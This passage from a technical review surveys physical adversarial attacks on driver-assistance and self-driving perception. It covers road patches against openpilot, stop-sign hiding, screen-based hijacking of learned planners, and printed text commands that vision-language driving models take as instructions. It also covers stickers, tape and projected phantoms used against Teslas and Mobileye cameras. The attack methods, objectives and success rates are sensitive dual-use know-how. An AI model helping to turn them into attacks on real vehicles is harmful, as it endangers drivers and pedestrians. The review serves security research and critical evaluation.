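(The 90.75% entry is probably a misprint, since no whole number of successes in 80 scenarios gives that figure.) The gap is large, but the motion model may not account for all of it, because the averaging attack also used only one frame. An attack that averaged over random views in many frames would have been a fairer comparison. Patch length had a large effect, and a 12-metre patch failed in a third of the scenarios. Splitting the full 36-metre patch into 15 pieces and keeping only the eight most heavily altered still gave a 93.8% success rate, while keeping six gave 76.3%.

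The patches tolerated errors in the predicted drive. With random errors that put the car a metre from its predicted position on average, the success rate was still 95%. Starting the car close to the edge of its lane lowered the rate to 88% at worst.

The preceding results came from digital patches. To test whether the effect survives printing, the team printed a road and a patch at 1:12 scale and filmed them with openpilot's official camera. The software's steering command was 0.9° to the right without the patch and 24.5° to the left with it, close to the 23.4° predicted from the digital version. The command stayed above 20° in all 12 lighting conditions and above 23° from all 45 positions.

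These angles show that the pattern still works after being printed and filmed, but the experiment covered only a limited range of light. The brightest condition, 1,210 lux, corresponds to midday under cloud, and bright sunlight is roughly 90 times stronger. The camera was also stationary, so the experiment could not show a lane departure. The patch was 12 metres long, a length that failed in a third of the recorded drives.

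In the simulator, the car drove at 65 mph beside a concrete barrier or at 45 mph towards an oncoming truck. It started 50 or 100 metres before the patch, at nine positions across the lane for each distance. It first steered towards the lane centre, then swung left when the patch took effect. One patch per scenario worked from all 18 starting positions. Without a patch, the car's average deviation was at most about 2 centimetres. The number of runs is unclear, because the description implies 180 per scenario but the results list 100. More importantly, the patch was 70 metres long, about twice as long as the longest one in the recorded drives, so the 100% success rate does not carry over to smaller patches.

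The simulated car had no collision warning or emergency braking, so the team tested a real car. They installed openpilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry, left Toyota's collision warning and emergency braking on, and put cardboard boxes just outside the lane on a little-used dead-end road. At about 28 mph, they replaced the lane network's output with a sequence saved from an attack in the simulator. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials, five times with its front and five with its side. In ten trials without the attack, it never touched them.

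The safety features helped very little. openpilot's lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detection that the attack had corrupted. Toyota's collision warning sounded in five of the ten trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The emergency brake never engaged. Sato and colleagues think Toyota designed it to act only when a collision is extremely likely. The use of cardboard boxes as obstacles may also have contributed. In *WIP*, a February 2021 workshop paper, Sato, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes were smaller than the objects in the crash demonstrations they used as models. A braking system might ignore a box at the roadside and still brake for a truck. The failure of the lane departure warning is the stronger finding, because it follows from openpilot's design.

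This test used no patch on the road, so it did not show whether a patch can fool the camera of a moving car. The injected sequence was also fixed in advance, whereas a live network would have received new images as the car turned and might have found the true lane line again or made larger errors. The team says it did not run the complete experiment because it had no access to a private track and because openpilot would not engage on the Camry below 28 mph, which made a live attack dangerous.

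### Driver reaction time as the test of success

The 2.5-second limit that Sato and colleagues set for a successful attack comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. Those times are for braking, but the team applied the limit to steering because they reasoned that a driver whose car steers itself is as passive at the wheel as an ordinary driver is at the brake. They consider 2.5 seconds a generous estimate of how quickly drivers react, and cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot had stopped working.

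The exact threshold hardly affects the result, because the cars left their lanes almost as fast as the steering allowed. If the front wheels start straight and turn at a constant rate $\omega$, a car with speed $v$ and wheelbase $\ell$ drifts sideways by roughly

$$y(t)=\frac{v^2\,\omega\,t^3}{6\,\ell}.$$

openpilot's actuation limit amounts to 25° a second at the steering wheel. With a typical steering ratio of 16 and a wheelbase of 2.65 metres, a car at 65 mph drifts 0.735 metres in about 0.80 seconds, and a car at 45 mph drifts 0.285 metres in about 0.74. The measured averages of about 0.9 seconds are close to these minimums. The formula also shows why a stricter steering limit would be a poor remedy. Because time enters as a cube, halving the permitted rate would delay the departure by only 26%, and stretching it to 2.5 seconds would require a limit about 30 times lower, with which the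 car would probably struggle on ordinary bends.

A driver who notices that the road looks odd could take over before the car leaves its lane. The team showed 100 paid online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk still images from a local road and asked whether they would take the wheel. For the two fainter patches, fewer than 15% said they would do so 2.5 seconds before the lane departure, about the same share as for an unpatterned repair patch. Even for the most conspicuous patch, fewer than 25% said they would take over before it began to affect the car. They had little reason to be suspicious, since none of the 11 companies whose manuals the team checked listed dirty road patches as a hazard for lane centring.

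This is weaker evidence than the timing. The participants were looking at pictures, not driving, and the team included only people who had said they would leave the system in charge on the same road without a patch. Sato and colleagues concede that the sample may not represent ordinary drivers and that a noisy pattern might make a real driver more alert. They reply that alertness shortens the time a driver takes to notice a problem, but not the time needed to move. The car leaves its lane about one second after the patch first affects it, and the driver needs 0.75 seconds to act, which leaves a quarter of a second to notice the problem.

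### Detection accuracy as a guide to driving

Developers usually compare lane networks on labelled photographs. The standard accuracy score is the share of sampled points on a lane line that the network places within 20 pixels of their labelled positions. A related score, F1, combines the share of real lines found with the share of reported lines that are real. A line counts as found if at least 85% of its points are within the same 20 pixels.

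Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, argue that these scores measure the wrong thing. They treat a point far ahead like one just in front of the bumper, although the near one matters more for steering. They also count an error on a neighbouring lane's line as heavily as one on the car's own. And if both detected lines are wrong in a way that keeps them parallel to the real ones, the car may still drive well. Sato and Chen propose instead to simulate the drive and take the largest distance between the car's position $L_t$ and the lane centre $C_t$:

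$$\max_{t\le T}|L_t-C_t| ,$$

with $T$ set to one second. They extended the dirty road patch to four publicly available lane networks of different designs and tested each on 100 one-second clips. The table gives the scores under attack, first for the networks as published and then after further training on similar roads.

| Network | F1 | Deviation | F1 after training | Deviation after training |
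|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.31 | 0.48 m | 0.30 | 0.52 m |
| UltraFast | 0.21 | 0.58 m | 0.16 | 0.62 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.13 | 0.38 m | 0.33 | 0.54 m |
| LaneATT | 0.14 | 0.72 m | 0.12 | 0.71 m |

As published, PolyLaneNet had the worst F1 score under attack but kept the car closest to the lane centre. Without an attack, the four networks had F1 scores from 0.50 to 0.84 but deviations from the lane centre of 0.18 to 0.21 metres, which would be practically the same for a driver.

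Sato and Chen report that without an attack, accuracy and F1 correlate negatively with deviation, at −0.55 or stronger, and conclude that better scores may even have made driving worse. This argument, one of the paper's main ones, is mistaken because a small deviation is good, so a useful score should correlate negatively with it. The results under attack support their case better, since the correlations lie between −0.28 and 0.08 and five of the eight are not statistically significant. The standard scores are therefore of some use for judging normal driving, but almost none for identifying which attacked scenes are dangerous.

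The reversal in the ranking depends on how the networks were trained. After further training, PolyLaneNet had the best F1 score and the second-smallest deviation, and LaneATT was worst on both. However, the correlations within each network stayed near zero.

Simulating every drive is slow, so Sato and Chen also devised a faster score. It uses the network's output for one frame, then assumes perfect lane detection and calculates how far the car still drifts. Under attack, its correlation with the full simulation is 0.93 or higher. Part of this agreement comes from the set-up, since both scores use the same controller and motion model, and the faster one starts from frames that the attack has already shifted.

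Later work partly weakens the criticism. Gamerdinger and colleagues (2024), in *LSM*, found that ordinary performance and safety go together in most scenarios, but that performance scores are misleading in some. *EPSM* (2025) adapts their metric to compare the average sideways error with a threshold based on lane and vehicle widths.

### Later versions and later attacks

The evidence for the dirty road patch attack is strong for the versions of openpilot that the team tested, 0.5.9 to 0.7.0, the last of which dates from December 2019. Patches computed for each version succeeded in 90% to 100% of scenarios. A patch computed for one version worked on another in only 63% of scenarios on average, so an old patch would probably fail on openpilot's later design, and an attacker would have to compute a new one. There seems to be no published test of a road patch against the newer design. By July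 2021, Sato and colleagues had informed 13 companies that develop lane centring, and ten had replied and begun to investigate, but the team tested only openpilot.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) came closest to updating the earlier work in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, which ran openpilot 0.9.7 in a closed-loop simulator. To study what happens after such errors, they overwrote the network's predicted curvature with errors of the size reported in earlier patch studies, without using a patch. Their simulation included a driver with a 2.5-second reaction time, a copy of openpilot's command limits, and emergency braking that was either switched off, fed by the corrupted network, or fed by an independent sensor.

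Steering attacks remained hard to stop, although highly alert drivers prevented notably more accidents. Unlike the Camry test, the simulations suggested that emergency braking can also prevent some sideways accidents. Chen and colleagues stress that emergency braking needs a separate sensor. The experiment tests how the newer software responds to a wrong curvature, but not how easily a patch could cause one.

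*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) assumes that the attacker can tamper with the training data, so that an ordinary object later triggers an error. In a test on 100 photographs, with no car driving, traffic cones triggered the intended wrong lane in 57. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) attacks networks that build a local map of the road as the car moves. These attacks are made from the roadside, an area that openpilot's old crop would have excluded.

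Ordinary road scenes can cause similar failures with no attacker. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rendered 94 simulated scenes with 14 kinds of misleading but natural pattern, such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks. Lane-detection accuracy fell by 5.27% on average, and by 7.2% for shadows. Despite these modest drops, closed-loop simulations with openpilot and with LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model, produced wrong decisions that ended in accidents.

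## Closed-loop experiments with signs, obstacles and learned planners

Until 2023, the evidence that an attacker could make a car run a stop sign consisted mainly of detection failures counted frame by frame. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether those failures still matter once tracking, planning and braking are included. The researchers tested three published attacks in five combinations with four detectors. On average the attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames, yet the simulated car stopped at the line every time. The researchers then redesigned two of the attacks to account for the whole driving system, and the car ran the sign in about 70% of runs.

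### Why the car still stopped

Wang and colleagues printed full-size signs, stood them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from the driving lane, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They divided this distance into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign in each range. A simulated car then drove towards a sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, ten times at each speed. The simulator reported the sign correctly in every frame, and the team's software randomly deleted some of these reports to match the detection rate measured at that distance. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and the speed controller from openpilot.

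This method is only partly closed-loop. The car's motion changes its distance from the sign, and so the chance of a detection, but the detector never receives images from the simulated drive. Deleting detections independently in each frame also makes long runs of misses rarer than on a road, where a detector that misses a sign in one frame tends to miss it in the next. The method may therefore understate what the attacks can do.

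Much of the result is due to the tracker, which starts a track after a few detections in a row and drops it only after a run of misses, six in Apollo's settings. In one of the five combinations, a car at 30 mph needed about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector YOLO v3 still detected the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames. At that rate, if frames fail independently, the chance that six given frames in a row all miss the sign is below one in a million. The attack was most effective at longer distances, where the car did not yet need to brake. A production car may keep track of an undetected sign for longer than these trackers do.

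The highest per-frame success rate, 71.2% for Eykholt and colleagues' attack on YOLO v2, is also misleading. It gives nine distance ranges equal weight, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector did not find a clean sign either. Counting a clean sign's misses in the same way gives 66.4%, so the attack added only 4.8 percentage points for this detector.

On the other hand, Wang and colleagues go too far when they write that earlier attacks "cannot achieve any system-level effects". The braking distances they quote imply a deceleration of 6 m/s², which they elsewhere treat as a car's maximum. In a further test they tried 3.4 m/s², with which a car at 35 mph needs about 36 metres to stop instead of 20. An unmodified attack on YOLO v5 then caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings, and in 50% with those of Autoware, an open-source driving system. (They give no rates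 for a clean sign under gentle braking, so some of these cars may simply have braked too late.)

Pedestrians were also easier to hide than signs. The simulated car hit pedestrians wearing a T-shirt printed with an adversarial pattern, an earlier attack, in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and the same three speeds. The paper gives no collision rate for an ordinary shirt, but the result at least shows that results for stop signs are a poor guide to results for other objects.

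### Designing the attack for the braking distance

The earlier attacks used expectation over transformation and drew the size of the sign uniformly from a range. A car approaching at constant speed sees a different mix. If the sign has true size $L$, the camera's focal length is $f$ and the distance is $D$, the sign's size in the image is $s=Lf/D$, and the share of frames at each size follows

$$p(s)\propto \frac{1}{s^2}.$$

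For example, a sign that is 20 pixels high at 40 metres is 40 pixels high at 20 metres and 80 at 10 metres. On a drive from 40 metres to 10, two-thirds of the frames show the sign at 20 to 40 pixels, but sampling heights uniformly between 20 and 80 pixels would draw only a third of the examples from that range.

As a second change, Wang and colleagues optimised the pattern only for distances between the car's braking distance and the distance at which the detector first finds a clean sign. Within the braking distance, the car can no longer stop before the line, even if it detects the sign. At distances beyond the upper limit, the detector doesn't find even a clean sign. The table gives the share of ten runs in which the car crossed the stop line, leaving out combinations that the team excluded because the car also ran a clean sign.

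| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Faster cars were easier to attack because they have to start braking farther from the sign, where it appears smaller and is easier to hide. The 10% result at 25 mph required an extra term in the objective to smooth the pattern. Correcting the mix of sizes alone produced violations in 20% of runs on average, and limiting the range alone produced them in 28%, so most of the gain came from doing both.

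The average success rate over all distances rose from 55% to 74%, a much smaller increase than in the violation rate. In the range that matters for braking, the success rate rose from 31% to 69%. To judge whether a detector is safe enough, a designer needs the success rate in the braking range, a rate that depends on the car's brakes and speed as well as on the network.

These results still relied on white-box access to the detector and on a simulated car. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a real car would run the sign.

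### Steering a car from the vehicle in front

Many newer planners use one network to turn camera images into a trajectory, so an attacker can target the driving decision directly. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked two such planners with a screen mounted on the back of a car driving about 12 metres ahead. Their system, JackZebra, was designed to lead the victim to a destination of the attacker's choice without a crash. The tests ran in the CARLA simulator, which renders a new image after each movement, so the loop was fully closed.

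The team first computed patches for five steering angles, from 18° left to 18° right. Write $V$ for the camera image, $m$ for the mask that marks the screen, $S$ for the planner's other inputs, such as navigation targets, and $y^*$ for the trajectory the attacker wants. Each patch $\delta$ solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\delta_b,\,\delta_s}\ L\Big(y^*,\ f\big((V+\delta_b)\odot(1-m)+\delta\odot m,\ S+\delta_s\big)\Big).$$

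The inner maximisation searches for small changes to the background ($\delta_b$) and to the other inputs ($\delta_s$) that make the patch fail. The outer minimisation then updates the patch to work despite them. This resembles adversarial training, except that it makes the patch robust instead of the model.

On the road, a rear camera and GPS let the attacker estimate the victim's sideways distance $l_v$ from the attacker's route and its heading error $\Delta\theta$. The software calculates a steering correction

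$$\Delta\phi=-k_l\,l_v-k_\theta\,\Delta\theta$$

and displays the patch whose angle is nearest to it. This is an ordinary feedback controller with patches in place of a steering wheel.

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on 39 routes with one to three junctions. They counted a hijack as successful if the victim came within 6 metres of the attacker's destination before a time limit. The victims were SimLingo, which builds on a small vision-language model, and TCP, a smaller conventional network. The attack succeeded against each on 34 of the 39 routes. Across both victims, it succeeded in 25 of 26 runs with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. Steering moved in the intended direction after only 73% of patch changes for SimLingo and 78% for TCP, so the attack depended on repeated correction. The researchers attributed most failures to simulator crashes, traffic lights and narrow roads.

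The experiment's main gap is that the paper reports no runs with the same lead car and a blank screen. A planner trained on ordinary traffic may tend to follow the car in front, so the lead car itself may account for some of the hijacks. One run that the paper describes in detail provides some evidence against this. The victim was behind a patch for driving straight but began to drift left, where its own route led, so the attacker switched to a patch for 6° right to keep it straight.

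The hijacked car drove fairly normally. It braked hard less than half as often as in ordinary driving along the same routes, and it ran no red lights. It broke the rule at two of five stop signs, where it stopped behind the lead car but not again at the line. Little in its driving would have triggered a safety filter that checks only for collisions and lane departures, because the car was safe at each moment but going to the wrong place.

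On one route, the attack steered the car the whole way in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light, but it failed in heavy rain and when low sun reflected off the screen. Patches computed on one version of TCP led two other versions along the full route in six of eight tests, and along 89% and 79% of it in the other two. Smoothing the parts of each image with unusually sharp contrasts, a known patch defence, reduced the hijacks from 13 to 9 on 14 short routes. However, four of the five cars that escaped had already covered at least 98% of the attacker's route.

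Sun and colleagues also tested the patches indoors on a small model car that followed another car with a phone screen on its back. The left, straight and right patches produced average steering angles of −20.5°, −5.3° and +13.1°, compared with +1.4° without a patch. The camera image changed with the car's motion, but the attacker showed a preset sequence and didn't react to the victim. The test shows that the patches can steer a physical car, but not that the route hijack works outside the simulator.

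Nguyen and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests on hardware, using model cars that followed a marked track at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each run lasted 13 seconds, and the attack started after five seconds. The fast gradient sign method disturbed the steering moderately and hardly slowed the software. Projected gradient descent disturbed the steering more, often with rapid oscillations, but took so long to compute that the frame rate dropped. Some of that disturbance may therefore come from the delay rather than the perturbation. The projected lane lines caused large steering errors without this delay.

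### Planner attacks tested without a closed loop

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) studied planners that keep a fixed list of candidate trajectories. A network scores every candidate from the camera images, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. If braking behind a lorry scores 2.10 and driving on scores 2.05, the attacker only has to move the difference by 0.05 to change the whole manoeuvre.

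Picking the highest score has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it during optimisation with a weighted average of the candidates $\tau^{(v)}$, where $\ell_v$ is the score of candidate $v$:

$$\hat\tau_\beta=\sum_v \operatorname{softmax}(\beta\,\ell_v)\,\tau^{(v)}.$$

As $\beta$ grows, this average approaches the trajectory the car would choose. The attacker then maximises a sum of terms that reward driving ahead regardless of traffic, drifting sideways and changing speed abruptly.

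The tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes. It scores the trajectory the planner chooses, but the test is open-loop because the planner never receives the images that trajectory would have produced. In the digital attack, the team changed the front camera's pixels by up to 8/255, with a new perturbation for each frame. In the patch attack, they pasted one fixed pattern onto nearby vehicles in every scene, scaled to cover half of each vehicle's bounding box. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planner was at fault for a collision. The rates without an attack differ between the two tests.

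| Planner | Digital attack: clean → attacked | Patch: clean → attacked | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% | 2.2% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 9.1% | 2.6% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% | 0.7% |

The patch barely affected GTRS-DP, although the digital attack raised its collision rate more than that of any other planner, so resistance to one kind of attack does not imply resistance to the other. The increase for GTRS-Dense was also small in absolute terms. Bouzidi and colleagues call such patches a "realistic and meaningful safety threat", which seems fair for DiffusionDrive in these scenes but not for all four planners. They did not print any of the patches.

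The reported attack success rates are too misleading to use for patches. By that measure, the patch succeeded 61% of the time against GTRS-DP, but a random pattern succeeded 55% of the time without causing more collisions. Presumably any fall in the planner's score counts as a success.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, used a painted vehicle to make a passing car brake for no reason. Most physical attacks try to have the same effect from every angle. This one uses the change of angle, so that the detected position of the painted vehicle shifts a little further with each frame and the tracker infers that it is cutting in. If $d_k$ is the shift in frame $k$ and $\bar s$ the desired increase per frame, the objective is

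$$\max_\delta\ \sum_k d_k-\lambda\sum_k\big(d_{k+1}-d_k-\bar s\big)^2 .$$

The team rendered the camouflage onto vehicles in three-frame clips from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, and passed the detections through two combinations of tracker, predictor and planner. None of these clips had been used to compute the camouflage. The loop was again open, because the recording fixes the camera's path. Averaged over three detectors and two types of vehicle, the shifts were 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres. The planner planned a deceleration of at least 3 m/s² in 55.3% of clips with one combination and 62.2% with the other.

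Steady growth in the shift mattered more than its size. With one detector, dropping the second term of the objective reduced the final shift from 0.68 to 0.51 metres. Hard braking fell much more, from 57.5% to 26.7% of clips in one combination and from 65.0% to 41.7% in the other. Dropping the first term left a shift of 0.12 metres, but the planner still braked hard in 15.8% and 23.3% of clips. Some of the braking in the main result may therefore have little to do with the illusion.

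The 87.5% in the paper's abstract refers to seven of eight clips, and the camouflage was computed on those same eight clips. The attack also hardly transferred between detectors, with a final shift of at most 0.13 metres.

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models, which take in camera images and describe the scene and the right action in words. The black-box attack tried random variations of a patch, using about 6,000 queries in all, and moved towards those that brought the model's answer closer in meaning to a target sentence. In one CARLA scene, a poster on a bus shelter was meant to make the model advise accelerating towards a pedestrian. In the other, a roadside billboard was meant to make it advise turning right, into a concrete barrier.

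| Model | Unsafe advice, no attack | Unsafe advice, attacked | Pedestrian mentioned, no attack | Pedestrian mentioned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

Fernandez and colleagues call the experiments closed-loop, but they score the advice given in each frame and report no collisions or vehicle paths. The patches clearly changed what the models wrote. The experiments don't show whether a car acting on that advice would have hit anyone, and the earlier stop-sign results are a reason not to assume that it would have.

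They argue that the errors last too long for a vote over several frames to remove them, citing average runs of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive wrong answers at half-second intervals. The highway figures are slightly inconsistent. The billboard is visible from 80 metres, a distance the car covers in 3.4 seconds at 85 km/h. That is enough time for about seven frames, but the average run for LeapVAD is 7.8. It is also unclear how far the attack was fitted to each model, since the description of the optimisation mentions querying Dolphins in one place and the models in general in another.

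### Printed commands

*CHAI* (2025) describes an attack that uses signs with short written commands, which a vision-language model takes as instructions. The attack optimises both the wording and the appearance of the signs. It changed the decisions of a system for emergency drone landings, a driving model called DriveLM and a tracking system called CloudTrack, with success rates of up to 93%. Printed signs also worked on a robotic vehicle. Filtering out all text would stop the attack, but a car has to obey some written signs, including those held up by road workers. *CHAI* therefore argues that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task, which is harder than recognising a suspicious pattern of pixels.

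## Tests on production cars

Carmakers keep the software in production cars secret, so researchers usually have to judge an attack by how the car moves or what its dashboard displays. Since 2019, teams have made one Tesla steer into the oncoming lane, another accelerate towards 85 mph after a 35 mph sign, and a third stop for a sign on a billboard. Attacks on newer cars have had less effect. One team tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, using four models from 2023 and 2024, and 28 had no effect.

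### Stickers at a crossroads

Keen Security Lab, the security research team of the Chinese technology company Tencent, attacked a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. Its paper *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how the team used a software flaw to take control of the car's driving computer. The team could then feed altered images to the neural network and read its output, but couldn't compute gradients, so it treated the network as a black box. The finished physical attacks needed no access to the car's software.

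The first target was the automatic wipers, which a neural network switches on when the camera image seems to show water on the windscreen. The team searched for a perturbation with particle swarm optimisation, which started from 50 random patterns and moved each towards the best ones found so far. A barely visible digital change raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team could not reproduce that change physically, so it ran a new search with the car's camera pointed at a television and found a pattern that worked as well as sprinkling water on the glass.

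The team then tried to hide a real lane line and to create a false one. Patches around a painted line removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest ones that worked were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. Keen Lab suspected that lines were hard to hide because Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered ones.

Creating a false line was much easier. Three tiny squares drawn into a camera image were enough for the network to detect a lane with high confidence. The team then stuck a few small markings, apparently arranged by hand, on the road at an intersection. The car, with Tesla's lane-centring feature Autosteer switched on, followed them into the oncoming lane. Autopilot checked whether some properties of detected lanes were plausible, but it steered using the camera's lane detection alone, and no check rejected a lane that led towards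 oncoming traffic. The report does not give the number of attempts, so it does not show how often the error happens.

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies with its announcement. Tesla called the lane result "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. It dismissed the wiper test, saying no driver would encounter a television directly in front of the windscreen. Tesla had fixed the main software flaw before receiving the report. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicly praised the research as "solid work", according to The Register (2019).

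### Tape on a speed-limit sign

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described optimised speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial recognition system in real driving. The security company McAfee then reported in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that a much simpler change could work. It tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Tesla's first generation of Autopilot hardware and an EyeQ3 camera system from the supplier Mobileye.

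McAfee first optimised stickers against its own webcam classifier. They transferred almost at once to the Mobileye system, which displayed a 35 mph limit as 85. The researchers then removed stickers to see how few they needed, and found that one strip of black tape about two inches long, which lengthened a stroke of the 3, was enough. Optimisation therefore contributed little to the final pattern, and the test shows a weakness in reading digits more than one to adversarial perturbations in the strict sense.

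The misreading could also affect the car's speed, because double-tapping the cruise-control lever in these Teslas set the target speed to the recognised limit. The car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, but the driver braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* therefore overstates the result when it reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph. McAfee describes the misreading as highly reproducible and lists the individual trials in a separate test matrix.

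McAfee had informed both companies in autumn 2019. Neither announced a fix for the existing cars, and Tesla said it would not correct that generation of hardware, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. Mobileye replied that a person could have misread the sign too, which is a fair point about an altered digit. McAfee says many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had changed it, but they could have read it as either 35 or 85.

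Mobileye also said that newer versions of its camera system dealt with the problem. McAfee tried the tape on a 2020 vehicle with the latest version and saw no misreading, though it calls this testing very limited. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, told Fortune (2020) that the weakness was common to the systems behind self-driving cars, not just Tesla's or Mobileye's. That may be true of neural networks in general, but a test on one camera generation could not show that the same sign would fool other makes.

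### Phantom signs and pedestrians

Later in 2020, in *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues used ordinary pictures of signs and people instead of optimised patterns. They called these pictures phantoms and tested whether driver-assistance systems would treat them as real objects. They tested a Tesla Model X, with Autopilot hardware versions 2.5 and 3, and the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device sold separately from the car.

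In one demonstration, the researchers inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. In another, they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, and the Tesla braked. The Mobileye device gave false notifications in response to phantom images on billboards.

Accounts differ on how briefly a phantom can appear and still work. The project page that Nassi and colleagues maintain gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives 420 milliseconds for the Tesla and 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye device. The project page's figure may be the Mobileye result, attributed to the Tesla by mistake. A driver could easily miss an image shown for either length of time.

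Like the lane lines that Nguyen and colleagues projected, phantoms are not adversarial perturbations in the strict sense. A network trained to resist small pixel changes could still be vulnerable to them, because it would classify the picture correctly and the error would be in treating a flat picture as a real obstacle or a valid instruction.

### A search for markings that drivers would miss

Keen Lab's stickers had to be small enough to escape the driver's attention, but still produce a clear lane in the network's output. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, turned this trade-off into an optimisation problem. Let $x$ describe a marking's size, position and brightness. The method looks for the marking with the highest score

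$$S(x)=\frac{V_{\text{lane}}(x)}{V_{\text{perturb}}(x)} .$$

The numerator is the sum of the network's lane confidence over the pixels of the false line, and the denominator is the total brightness the marking adds to the camera image. A faint marking therefore scores well if it makes the network detect a lane with high confidence. Because the team again had no access to gradients, it compared five search methods that need only the score. Particle swarm optimisation worked best.

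For each of five camera images, the search found a marking that created a false lane, with scores ranging from 108 to 579. The two highest scores came from images of clean ground with no other objects, where a faint line is easier to detect. The best markings were long and narrow, more like a scratch than a painted line. The researchers then put stickers of this kind on a road and drove towards them. The network detected the false lane in both bright and dark conditions, and more strongly when the sticker ran parallel to the road.

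The last test was at a crossroads, where there is a gap in the painted lines. With Autosteer on and an average speed above 40 km/h, the car followed the false lane and moved 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane. Jing and colleagues do not report how many times they ran this test.

"Too Good to Be Safe" is presented as the first investigation of lane detection in a real vehicle, which overlooks Keen Lab's 2019 report. Several of the researchers worked at Keen Lab, and they used the same Tesla model, hardware and software version. The two publications therefore do not independently confirm each other, and neither shows how later software would have behaved. The researchers may have stayed with version 2018.6.1 because it still had the flaw that Keen Lab used to get into the driving computer. Tesla fixed the flaw in version 2018.24, which made cars safer but also removed a way for outsiders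 to examine the neural network.

When Jing and colleagues told Tesla about the attack, the company confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour and stressed that drivers must still pay full attention. Tesla mentioned no plan for a fix. The researchers object that the driver would have no time to react. They calculate that the car needs 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways, and cite reaction times of 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for unexpected events.

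That calculation is probably wrong. A car at 40 km/h moves 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds if it is already travelling at 30° to the road, so the figure seems to omit the time needed to turn. To move that far in that time from a straight course, the car would need a constant sideways acceleration of about 1.2 g, more than ordinary tyres can provide. At 0.4 g, which is still a hard swerve, the same movement takes about 1.6 seconds. An alert driver might then have time to begin correcting, although the car would enter the oncoming lane before moving the full 5.1 metres. The objection still partly applies to a distracted driver, but the experiment didn't measure how drivers respond.

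### Four recent models

All these demonstrations involved Tesla cars or Mobileye cameras. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) was the first comparison across several makes. Ningfei Wang, who led the study, also led the 2023 stop-sign simulations. The team borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the paper does not identify which four were tested. It labels them C1 to C4 and gives no software versions.

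The three attacks were Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method for detectors, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). Each was meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. They optimised each pattern on two freely available detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars' unknown networks.

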